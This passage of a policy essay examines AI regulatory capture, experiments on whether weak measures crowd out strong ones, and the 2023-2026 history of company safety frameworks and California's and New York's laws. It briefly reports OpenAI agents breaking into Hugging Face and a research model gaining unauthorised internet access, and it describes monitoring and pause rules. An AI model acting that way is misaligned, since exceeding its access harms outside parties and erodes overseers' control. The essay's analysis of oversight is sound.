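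Companies can also play governments off against each other. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) argues that governments use AI rules to promote national interests, while companies sometimes try to capture those rules. If countries' rules differ, companies can exploit the gaps but also face incompatible duties. Like-minded countries may respond by forming clubs that harmonise their rules. A shared standard would close the gaps, but companies that captured it would capture every member's rules at once, and no member could easily tighten them alone.

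Campaign money is a more direct test of Callander's claim that growth becomes political power. Callander warned of the crypto industry, which used its companies' enormous market value to become the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. In 2026 the AI industry had a comparable political group, Leading the Future, whose early backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, supported candidates who wanted stronger safety rules.

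The two groups opposed each other in the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Public First backed Alex Bores, who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future tried to defeat him. Leicht wrote that even $19 million could not win Bores the seat. The money made Bores better known and started a national argument about technology companies in elections, but Micah Lasher won, and because he had been the favourite from the start, it is hard to credit either side's spending with the result. Leicht thought the spending, like the advertisements against Trahan, did more harm by frightening politicians away from the subject.

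*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the newsletter Transformer, judged that the industry's groups did poorly in the general election and the pro-safety groups did well. By then the industry had also lost much of the public sympathy on Callander's list. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers and the White House had come to see AI leaders as a political liability. The industry's political power, at least in elections, has therefore not kept pace with its enormous growth, but an industry needs only one friendly veto player to stop a bill.

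The split in the industry looks a little like Callander's second remedy, although nobody planned it. Anthropic put its own money into safety advocacy, and Leicht expected many newly rich employees of AI companies to do the same. This weakens the industry as a single interest group, but also means people with a financial stake in the leading developers pay for part of the campaign to regulate them, and critics soon made use of that.

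### The capture charge of late 2026

Each side of the American debate has accused the other's proposals of regulatory capture. In June, safety groups said that the preemption clause in the House draft showed industry capture of the worst kind. On November 30, when Amodei proposed mandatory tests, outside evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development, an opponent of such rules made the same charge.

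VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". Sacks argued that large developers could absorb the rules' fixed costs, especially if they sold only one family of models, but that the makers of many small custom models could not. In October he had made a related complaint about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill applied to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and Sacks predicted that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

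Sacks has a point that fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.1 percent of it, and one with $20 million pays half. A fixed compute threshold also covers smaller companies over time. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run at the threshold that costs $40 million today will cost $10 million in four years.

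Legislators can deal with most of this by adding a revenue test. Under the $500 million test in the House draft, the same compliance cost could never exceed 2 percent of a covered company's revenue. Small firms have also often benefited from regulation. The oil import limits that Stigler criticised gave the smallest refineries a quota equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8 percent. But exempting small developers has a drawback, because, as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

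According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks would prefer that developers slow down voluntarily if they think they should, and that product liability discipline them. Liability needs no approval agency that companies could capture, but it works mainly after the harm has happened, so it is little help against a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

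Amodei had answered the general charge of capture before Sacks repeated it. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had argued for regulation for years, even when people accused it of capture. Anthropic's June proposal, described in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, applied only to models above a compute threshold, let the government block a release only over four named risks, and called for protection against political favouritism. In November Amodei added that only a legal mandate could ensure that every company complied. The threshold meets part of the objection about small firms, and Amodei explains why a law might be needed, but he says little in these replies about where the threshold should be.

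They also do not remove the suspicion that a slowdown would suit the company proposing it. Karpf observed that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, which was costly while competitors were free to continue.

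### Telling capture from useful expertise

Developers know things about their models that nobody else does, so a government that ignored them would write worse rules. Amodei runs a leading developer and Sacks is a venture capitalist, and each argues for rules that would suit people in his position. A proposal is better judged by what it would make companies do than by its supporters' motives.

An audit requirement probably reflects the risk if it depends on a model's dangerous capabilities, but probably not if it depends on having a large compliance department. A company's factual claims also deserve more trust when outside researchers, or rivals who would lose from the rule, can check them.

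Amodei compared the evaluators that Anthropic invited into its offices to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Someone who sincerely wants oversight should be willing to let the government choose the evaluators and punish a company that ignores them. Amodei's call for a power to block models largely meets this standard, and is much more than a company would need just to burden its rivals.

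Hellman's findings suggest another test. A company that is using a partial rule to protect itself should support the first step and then oppose the second. Anthropic has so far supported both. It backed the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and in June Amodei said it was time to go beyond transparency to binding rules. But those laws gave Anthropic little income to protect, and it risks little by supporting a bill that may never pass. A harder test would come if a federal law created a national standard and a profession of licensed auditors, and someone then proposed replacing both with an agency that could refuse a licence.

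## Whether weak measures reduce demand for strong ones

A weak measure, such as a partial law, can also reduce public support for a strong one, an effect researchers call *crowding out*. TheClean.org campaigned against the 2009 climate bill because it feared this effect, and Dickens raises the same concern under the name regulation fatigue. Companies can try to exploit the effect by adopting voluntary measures to make binding law less likely, a tactic known as *forestalling*.

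We can't observe what would have happened in 2009 without the climate bill, but experiments can isolate the effect of a weak measure on support for a strong one. Researchers tell a randomly chosen group about a weak measure, then check whether fewer people in it support a strong measure than in a group that wasn't told about the weak one. Most of these experiments concern the environment, and their results conflict.

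### A green default and a carbon tax

In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments, mostly about a tax of $40 per ton of carbon. The weaker measure was a nudge, a policy that steers people's choices without forbidding any. It would put households on a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out.

In the first experiment, 201 people imagined that they were policymakers. Half of them could pass the tax or do nothing, and 70 percent passed it. The other half could pass the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55 percent passed the tax.

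In some of the later experiments, everyone decided on the two policies one after the other, so "without the nudge" in the table can also mean that people decided on the tax before they read about the nudge.

| Strong policy | Support without the nudge | Support with the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, first experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Carbon tax, larger repeat | 72% | 63% |
| Carbon tax, with its costs stressed | 46% | 38% |
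| Carbon tax, costs stressed, new group | 45% | 26% |
| Same tax, but with a pension nudge | 44% | 44% |
| Carbon tax, nudge offered first | 61% | 43% |
| Bigger social security tax, pension nudge offered first | 59% | 41% |
| Carbon tax, policy school graduates | 76% | 59% |
| Bigger social security tax, policy school graduates | 64% | 54% |
| Carbon tax, last experiment | 70% | 60% |

Four of these falls are each small enough to be due to chance. But together, the environmental experiments show an average effect of 0.30 standard deviations, which is modest but hard to dismiss as chance. The policy school graduates were no more resistant to the effect than anyone else, although more than half of them had held jobs involving public policy.

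The pension nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to pass two policies at once. The order of the questions did not explain the results either, because deciding on the tax first did not lower support for the nudge. Hagmann and his colleagues think the nudge gave people false hope that they could solve the problem cheaply. In the last experiment, the tax had the support of 72 percent of people who read that the nudge would cut emissions only slightly, and 60 percent of those who did not. Support for the nudge itself hardly changed.

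False hope can't be the whole explanation, since the nudge also reduced support for the tax among people who knew that the tax would do more. Some of them may have had good reason to change their minds, because a tax they thought barely worth its cost might not be worth it if a nudge already cuts emissions a little.

### When companies act first

Nudges are government policies, but in AI the weak measures have often come from companies. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested how voluntary industry programmes affect support for regulation among voters, environmental activists and government officials. They covered six environmental issues, including a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink. All three groups supported strict regulation less after learning of a fairly modest voluntary programme, most of all when every company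 in the industry had joined.

The results for activists and officials are particularly relevant to AI, because few voters follow what developers promise. A voluntary programme could prevent a law even if it satisfied only the people who would campaign for or write that law.

Dennis Kolcava, Lukas Rudolph and Thomas Bernauer reached a similar conclusion in Switzerland, reporting that voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure to regulate what companies do abroad. NRP 73's *Voluntary corporate environmental initiatives* lists their article among a research project's publications.

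Other evidence points the opposite way. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) reports two studies of how people respond when a company announces a change to a controversial practice. One example, from the American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, is McDonald's decision to stop selling eggs from caged hens. Dana and Nadler thought such an announcement might satisfy people or might alert them to a problem that needed a law. They found that it could increase support for legislation, although the effect depended on people's political orientation.

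These findings may be compatible, because the studies asked about different kinds of laws. Malhotra and his colleagues asked about rules much stricter than the companies' own measures, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make everyone adopt the same practice. When McDonald's gives up caged eggs, it shows that companies can afford a ban, and that a law could make its competitors do the same. By the same reasoning, published company safety frameworks might build support for a law that requires such frameworks, but weaken support for a licensing requirement.

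California's votes on egg laws fit this reading. In 2018, after McDonald's and many other companies had promised to go cage-free, 63 percent of voters approved a law requiring cage-free housing for hens, even though it would raise egg prices. A looser measure had passed by almost the same margin in 2008, before most of those promises. The promises do not seem to have reduced demand for a law, but it is unclear from two votes whether they increased it.

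### Experiments that found no crowding out

Climate researchers have had a similar argument about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, for example with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. Critics fear that people who hear about it will see less need to cut emissions.

In April 2024, researchers at the University of Chicago tested whether reading about geoengineering reduces support for other climate policies among 2,509 Americans. After a short explanation of global warming, one group read a balanced description of geoengineering, another read about the need to cut emissions, another read both, and the rest read nothing more. Everyone then rated eight climate policies, including a carbon tax. None of the messages had a statistically significant effect on support for these policies. Support among people who read both messages was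 only 0.05 standard deviations higher than among those who read neither.

The description of geoengineering did change other opinions. It made people more doubtful that technology could solve global warming without big cuts in emissions, and more worried that failing to cut them would force the world to use dangerous technology. Some people evidently took the backup plan as a sign of how bad things were. If a law requires AI companies to plan for losing control of their models, the public could likewise infer that experts think this might happen.

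Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, tested for crowding out in Iran and Australia. In their first experiment, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students each rated the effectiveness of ten climate measures. For some people, eight of the ten were changes in personal behaviour and two were government policies. Others saw the reverse, or an equal mix. The second experiment, with 624 members of the Australian public, was designed to make crowding out as likely as possible. People rated eight personal energy measures, rated eight government energy measures, or took a science quiz. The type of measures people saw did not significantly affect their support for government climate policy, or their beliefs about how responsible the government was, in either experiment.

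The second experiment had about 208 people in each group. A simple comparison of groups that size would detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, the average in the carbon tax experiments, about 86 percent of the time, but would detect an effect half that size only about a third of the time. The result is therefore good evidence against a large effect from this kind of exposure, but weak evidence against a small one. There was one hint of crowding out, though only a correlation: members of the Australian public who said they encountered more personal measures in daily life supported climate policy slightly less.

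### The foot in the door

Some people hope that weak measures will increase demand for strong ones rather than crowd it out, through what psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. They have studied it since 1966, when *Compliance without Pressure* (Freedman and Fraser) reported two experiments in which people who had agreed to a small request were more likely to agree to a larger one. This happened even when a different person made the second request, so if the effect carries over to politics, the first law and the next could have different campaigners.

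Later reviews were less encouraging. The 1983 meta-analysis that Dickens cited had mixed results. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* describes another, which found a small effect even under the best conditions. The correlation was 0.17, so the first request explained about 3 percent of the variation in how people responded to the second. The effect appeared only for socially useful causes and depended on whether people got an incentive for agreeing to the first request.

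*The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) argues that results are inconsistent because several psychological processes operate at once. People who grant a small request may start to see themselves as supporters of the cause and want to be consistent, but they may also resent being pressed for more. Self-image could explain why incentives matter, because someone who got something in return has less reason to conclude they care about the cause. If legislators work the same way, a senator who accepts AI safety rules only in exchange for preemption may be no more willing to support the next set.

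These experiments mostly concern favours that one person asks of another, so the foot-in-the-door effect may well not apply to legislators. A legislator answers to voters, donors and a party, and often has to vote on a subject again whether or not the earlier vote changed anyone's self-image. The effect is also too small and unreliable to be the only reason for passing a weak law.

### When crowding out appears

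Crowding out is more likely when the weak measure looks sufficient. Correcting people's beliefs about the green default removed the effect. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) describes an experiment in which voluntary energy savings crowded out support most strongly among people who thought the savings made enough progress. In one experiment on geoengineering, a very optimistic description suggesting that little more was needed lowered support for emissions cuts, but a more moderate description did not.

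However, members of the Australian public in Ghasemi and colleagues' second experiment rated personal and government measures as about equally effective, and reading about the personal ones still did not reduce their support for government policy. The carbon tax experiments may have had different results because people in them decided on one strong policy, often with the weak one available as an alternative. In the experiments with null results, people mostly read information and then gave their opinions of many policies. Politicians' decisions are usually like those in the carbon tax experiments, because politicians vote on a particular bill and can point to whatever already exists as a reason to vote no.

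For company programmes, at least, demand for a law also depends on how much of the industry has joined. If half has joined, people can see that a law would still cover the rest, but that reason for a law no longer applies once everyone has joined. Leading AI developers came fairly close to full coverage in 2023, when 15 companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House.

Framing can also help. Raimi recommends telling people plainly how little a small measure will achieve and describing it as a step towards a larger goal. In one experiment that Ghasemi and colleagues cite, recalling past environmental actions made people less supportive of a carbon tax, but the effect disappeared and even reversed when they thought about how those actions fitted their values. The White House commitments had some of this framing, in that the companies intended to follow them until regulations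 on the same issues came into force, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

Raimi also recommends choosing small measures that resemble the desired policy. The carbon tax experiments raise a doubt about this, since only the nudge on the same subject reduced support for the tax. Resemblance can probably either raise or lower support for the stronger policy. A person who buys an efficient car may become more sympathetic to efficiency rules, but a weak measure aimed at the same problem can also look like a replacement for the strong one. Supporters of a weak AI law would therefore have to say which dangers it does not address, and some will not want to, since legislators who have just passed a bill have good reason to present it as a major achievement.

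### What is known about AI

No published experiment appears to test whether a weak AI law or a company's voluntary safety policy reduces support for a stronger AI law, though several polls and experiments come close.

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports the closest evidence, a June 2026 poll that asked 1,007 likely American voters to choose between pairs of policies. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 percent chose a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21 percent chose the ban. Similarly, support for banning local data centres was 57 percent when the alternative was to allow them with no AI rules, and 38 percent when the alternative was to allow them with rules on safety, transparency and jobs.

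People may not have changed their minds between the two questions, even though the result looks like large-scale crowding out. Someone who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least will choose the ban when the alternative is no regulation and reject it when standards are on offer. The standards in the poll were also fairly strong, since they would require companies to prevent their models from helping to create bioweapons or escaping human control. Still, the result should worry people who want a ban. If Congress passed standards that voters believed in, the ban would lose most of its supporters without anyone having misled them. The public would then be in the same position as the veto player in the bargaining problem who has become comfortable with the status quo.

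Voluntary measures seem much less likely to satisfy Americans. In the same poll, 62 percent preferred government-led safety standards and 24 percent preferred company-led ones. Many Americans also distrust AI companies, which should make them harder to reassure with company promises. In August 2023, weeks after the first companies signed the White House commitments, 82 percent of voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, a more recent survey of over 1,600 Americans, found that people trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic to judge whether an AI model was safe.

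Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, showing them pairs of imaginary AI policies that differed in their aims, in who was in charge, and in whether they were national or international. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy that put safety before innovation. They were only about 3 points more likely to choose one that put the government in charge instead of technology companies, and for AI in the workplace the researchers detected no difference. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. These results give some reason for caution, because people who care far more about safety than about who provides it might accept a voluntary programme if it looked strict enough.

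*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) includes a small experiment on how safeguards affect opinion, though it was not about regulation. Members of the public imagined working at a technology company whose largest AI model had developed experiences of its own. About 42 percent of those told nothing about safeguards against the model suffering supported the project. Support was 48 percent among those told that safeguards existed, a difference that could be due to chance, and 21 percent among those told that there were none. Perhaps people assume that some safeguards exist unless told otherwise. If so, a weak AI law adds little to existing complacency, and a campaign that shows how little regulation applies could raise demand for more rules.

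*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) also found in experiments that people who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections became more likely to support a complete stop to AI development. Without that information, 39 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats supported a stop. A transparency law could therefore increase demand for stronger rules if it revealed alarming facts, as Dickens hopes, but it would reduce demand if companies published little except reassurance.

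### From survey answers to law

A fall in stated support may not change what people do. Research on the door-in-the-face technique, in which a person makes a large request, is refused and then makes a smaller one, shows a gap between what people say and what they do. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) reports a correlation of 0.126 between using the technique and people saying yes. The correlation with people then doing what they had agreed to was 0.052, which was not statistically significant.

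Public support has also been a poor predictor of American AI law. In the August 2023 poll, 56 percent of voters wanted a federal agency to regulate AI and 14 percent did not, but Congress has not created one. Only 16 percent of voters in the June 2026 poll would have barred states from regulating AI, yet almost every serious federal bill has included preemption.

Public opinion counts for more in a referendum, and the Swiss research on voluntary initiatives took place against the background of a real one. *Public demand for extraterritorial environmental and social public goods provision* (Rudolph, Kolcava and Bernauer, 2022) describes the Responsible Business Initiative, a campaign to put binding duties on companies into the Swiss constitution. In November 2020 the initiative won 50.7 percent of the vote but failed because most cantons rejected it. A weaker law, which parliament had prepared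 as an alternative, then took effect. Voters knew about this alternative, and in such a close vote it could have deprived the initiative of its popular majority, but it didn't.

Whether a step that lowers public support does net harm depends on how much the lost support reduces the chance of a stronger law. In the first example, the step broke even at a two-point fall in the chance of the better regime. If that step cut public support by 15 points, as the nudge did in the first carbon tax experiment, it would do net harm only if each lost point of support reduced that chance by more than about 0.13 points. Nobody has measured this effect for AI laws. It is probably smallest when support is far above or below what a law needs. In the June 2026 poll, mandatory standards had 78 percent support against no regulation, and would still have 63 percent after a 15-point fall. The same fall would leave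 a ban that started at 63 percent with minority support.

Most of these experiments also measured opinions within minutes of people reading about a policy, while a real campaign for a stronger law takes months or years. In that time the effect could fade, or a new incident could outweigh it. It could also grow if politicians kept telling voters that they had solved the problem. Most of the experiments recorded whether people agreed with a policy, but not whether they would call a legislator, give money or change their vote because of it. TheClean.org was worried about that kind of effort, which people can stop making while still telling pollsters that they want a stronger law.

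## Company safety frameworks as a test case, 2023 to 2026

The survey experiments lasted minutes, but AI companies have had voluntary safety policies for more than three years. Anthropic published the first *responsible scaling policy* in September 2023, promising to add protections as its models became more dangerous. Supporters of strong AI regulation immediately disagreed about whether such policies would lead to regulation or replace it. Enough has happened since then to compare their expectations with what followed.

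### How a responsible scaling policy works

In a responsible scaling policy, a company names the capabilities that would make a model too dangerous for its current protections and lists the protections required at each level of danger. It promises to test for those capabilities and to stop training or releasing models if the required protections are not ready in time.

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASL) on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling germs. A model reached ASL-3 if it would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, or if it succeeded half the time on a set of tasks that tested whether it could survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic then had to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that thieves without government backing were unlikely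 to steal them. Before Anthropic released the model, world-class experts had to try to get dangerous help from it and fail.

To get warning before a model became dangerous, Anthropic promised to run the tests each time the model's effective compute, a measure of computing power adjusted for better methods, had grown fourfold. It also intended to set the warning threshold low enough that a model reaching it would need a further sixfold increase to become dangerous. A model that fell just short of the threshold at one test could then grow only fourfold before the next, which would still leave it below the danger level.

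The science of testing was not good enough for this. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its log of policy changes that it could not predict the sixfold margin with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and in some tests it had not used basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

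Without the promise to stop, a scaling policy would be little more than a testing plan. In 2023, people argued mostly about whether companies would keep that promise and whether governments would make it compulsory.

### Four positions and what they predicted

Simeon Campos, who was working on European and international AI standards, thought the policies were poor risk management. In other dangerous industries, a company or its regulator decides how much risk to tolerate, searches systematically for things that could go wrong, and estimates how likely they are. American regulators, for example, expect a nuclear reactor design to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. The scaling policies started from a short list of capabilities and gave no probabilities, so nobody could tell how much risk remained below each threshold.

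Campos also objected to escape clauses that would let a company continue development if a less careful rival was pulling ahead, because every developer thinks of itself as the careful one. He expected companies to promote a weak version of the idea as a way to be safe without slowing progress. He thought policymakers would struggle to tell it from an ambitious version and would probably write the weak one into law.

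Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's scaling policy, called such policies "pauses done right". He argued that campaigners for an immediate pause gave companies and governments nothing definite to agree to, whereas a scaling policy set the conditions for stopping and restarting. He also argued that companies would find it easier to give up a future model than one they were already selling. Once most companies had signed up, governments would make the rules compulsory for the rest. No company would then be able to scale up a model that might seize power until it understood the model well enough to show it was safe.

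Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team, now the separate organisation METR, developed the idea of scaling policies. He did not think these policies could replace law, but he expected them to make effective regulation more likely (p1 above p0 in the break-even condition) by showing legislators what companies could already do and by making serious precautions look normal. He said he would have "significant reservations" about the policies if he thought they made regulation harder.

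Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies, would have paused AI development immediately if it had been up to him. Few people agreed, so he defended the policies as a compromise, since people who thought the danger remote could still agree to stop if particular capabilities appeared. He accepted that governments might mistake the policies for a complete answer. But he expected legislators to treat company policies as a minimum if political support for strict rules was strong, and he thought a conditional pause would still be better than nothing if support was weak. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, and he joined the company himself in 2025.

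| Writer | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Campos | Companies use the escape clauses, and governments copy weak policies | Companies keep costly promises, or laws set limits on risk |
| Hubinger | Governments turn the policies into binding conditions for scaling | Laws arrive without the condition to stop |
| Christiano | Strong regulation becomes more likely than it would have been | Politicians use the policies as a reason not to legislate |
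| Karnofsky | The policies become a minimum for law, or at least keep conditional pauses alive | Companies drop the pauses while the law is still weak |

### How the promises changed

Other companies followed quickly. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework on December 18, 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies pledged to publish such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 companies had followed Anthropic by early 2026, so Hubinger was right that companies would sign up.

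The promises to stop did not last as well. In the February 2025 revision of its framework, Google DeepMind warned that it might not apply its protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones. The next version, in September 2025, covered more dangers, including models that manipulate people or resist human control, but kept this condition.

OpenAI followed in April 2025. It had said it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk, but Fortune (2025) reported that it would now consider releasing one with "critical" risk if a rival already had. The old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, so the main change was the exception for rivals. OpenAI insisted it would make any such adjustment cautiously, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*.

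Anthropic's original policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened this clause to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic first applied the standard eight days later, when it released Claude Opus 4.

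The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped its commitment to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protecting model weights against hostile governments moved to the second category. Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, which it can miss without breaking the policy, and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. It did not lower any protections already in place, and in April it added a reminder that it remains free to pause.

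Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its models had come close to the thresholds without clearly crossing them. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a large laboratory trial did not show that it was high. Second, the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and economic growth. Third, some of the protections that the old policy implied for later models were probably impossible for one company to provide alone, because defending model weights against the most capable governments is "currently not possible", according to the research organisation RAND.

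Some of the policy's supporters felt deceived. In the comments on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), one critic said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. Karnofsky replied that he had never counted on a voluntary pause and wished the original policy had not seemed to promise one.

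Williams and Freund first viewed the rewrite negatively, then became more positive. As they saw it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and eventually used the escape clause. They preferred an open admission to either. But they worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

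Campos predicted this part of the history best. All three leading developers made important protections depend on what their competitors did, and Anthropic, which had promised most clearly to pause, withdrew that promise before having to act on it. Karnofsky's fallback also did worse than he had hoped. The conditional pause was supposed to be most useful if political support for regulation was weak, but Anthropic gave weak support as one of its reasons for dropping it.

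The policies still did some good directly. Anthropic developed better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons because ASL-3 required them. Karnofsky thinks this work, which needed many departments to cooperate, would have had lower priority without the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. These direct benefits count toward b in the break-even condition, and critics who call the policies empty leave them out.

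### The threshold that slowed OpenAI

In February 2026 Karnofsky also wrote that he did not believe any leading developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Six months later OpenAI came close to doing so. On August 7 it said that it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at that level needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if there are no plans to release it.

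According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Much of the other work on Astra had to wait until it met stricter security rules. OpenAI also extended its automatic monitoring, which now takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers. If staff can't rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity.

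Campos would not have expected a company to accept such costs, but the framework was only part of the reason OpenAI did. OpenAI cited both the Astra result and a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face as reasons for slowing down. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the threshold would have led it to slow down without the break-in. The framework had also failed to prevent the break-in. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training and test run in which models could use tools.

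OpenAI said in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the changes were part of a wider tightening and not only a reaction to the break-in. It paused training and testing of its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

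OpenAI loosened its promises in 2025 but tightened its practice in 2026. When a law copies what companies do, its strictness depends on when legislators copy it, which in California and New York was 2025.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to large developers, defined by training compute and revenue. Each must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests its models against them, chooses protections and secures its model weights. The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

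The developer must then follow its own framework, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The developer also has to publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Every three months, it normally has to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. Employees who report serious dangers get legal protection.

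New York's RAISE Act was originally stronger than California's law, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators bring the two close together. It will apply from January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. A first violation can cost $1 million and later ones $3 million.

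The two laws cover the parts of a scaling policy unequally:

| Part of a scaling policy | What the state laws require |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Publish them, but the company decides where they are |
| Tests | Explain the methods and summarise the results |
| Protections | Explain the company's chosen protections and apply them |
| Promise to stop | Nothing, unless the company puts it in its legal framework |

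The first three rows come largely from existing company practice. The California legislature noted in SB 53 that major developers already published such frameworks, but that some did not report consistently or fully enough. This is very close to Hubinger's prediction that once most companies had made commitments, governments would compel the rest to do the same. OpenAI's legal framework still lists METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies as one of its sources.

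California's law went beyond the voluntary policies by adding incident reports, protection for employees and fines. The fines are especially important because a company that ignored its own framework in 2024 risked little more than embarrassment. But a company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

Companies have also separated their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps its scaling policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, as a separate document. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets California's law and the European code for general-purpose models. Its Preparedness Framework remains separate and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. If a company breaks a promise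 that appears only in its voluntary document, the state probably can't fine it. A company that is legally required to follow its own framework also has a reason to promise less in it.

Legislators had tried to impose duties that companies had not already accepted for themselves, but in each case politicians blocked or removed them. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and would have required yearly outside audits. The New York legislature passed a similar ban on dangerous releases in June 2025 but dropped it in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

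Campos's prediction was therefore fairly accurate here too. The laws copied the policies' form without adding any limit on risk, and companies still choose their own thresholds. Hubinger was right about the first stage of his plan, in which voluntary policies became compulsory, but the states left out the condition that was supposed to stop dangerous scaling. He acknowledged this in the discussion below Karnofsky's post, writing that people should now put less weight on the hope that scaling policies would lead to strong regulation.

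It was too early to dismiss that hope. Seven months later, senators were drafting a bill to let the federal government block unsafe models, which would be a much stronger check than any company's promise to stop. If it passes, the state laws will look like an early stage of regulation, as Hubinger and Christiano hoped, though the incident at Hugging Face may have done more to bring about the bill than any company policy.

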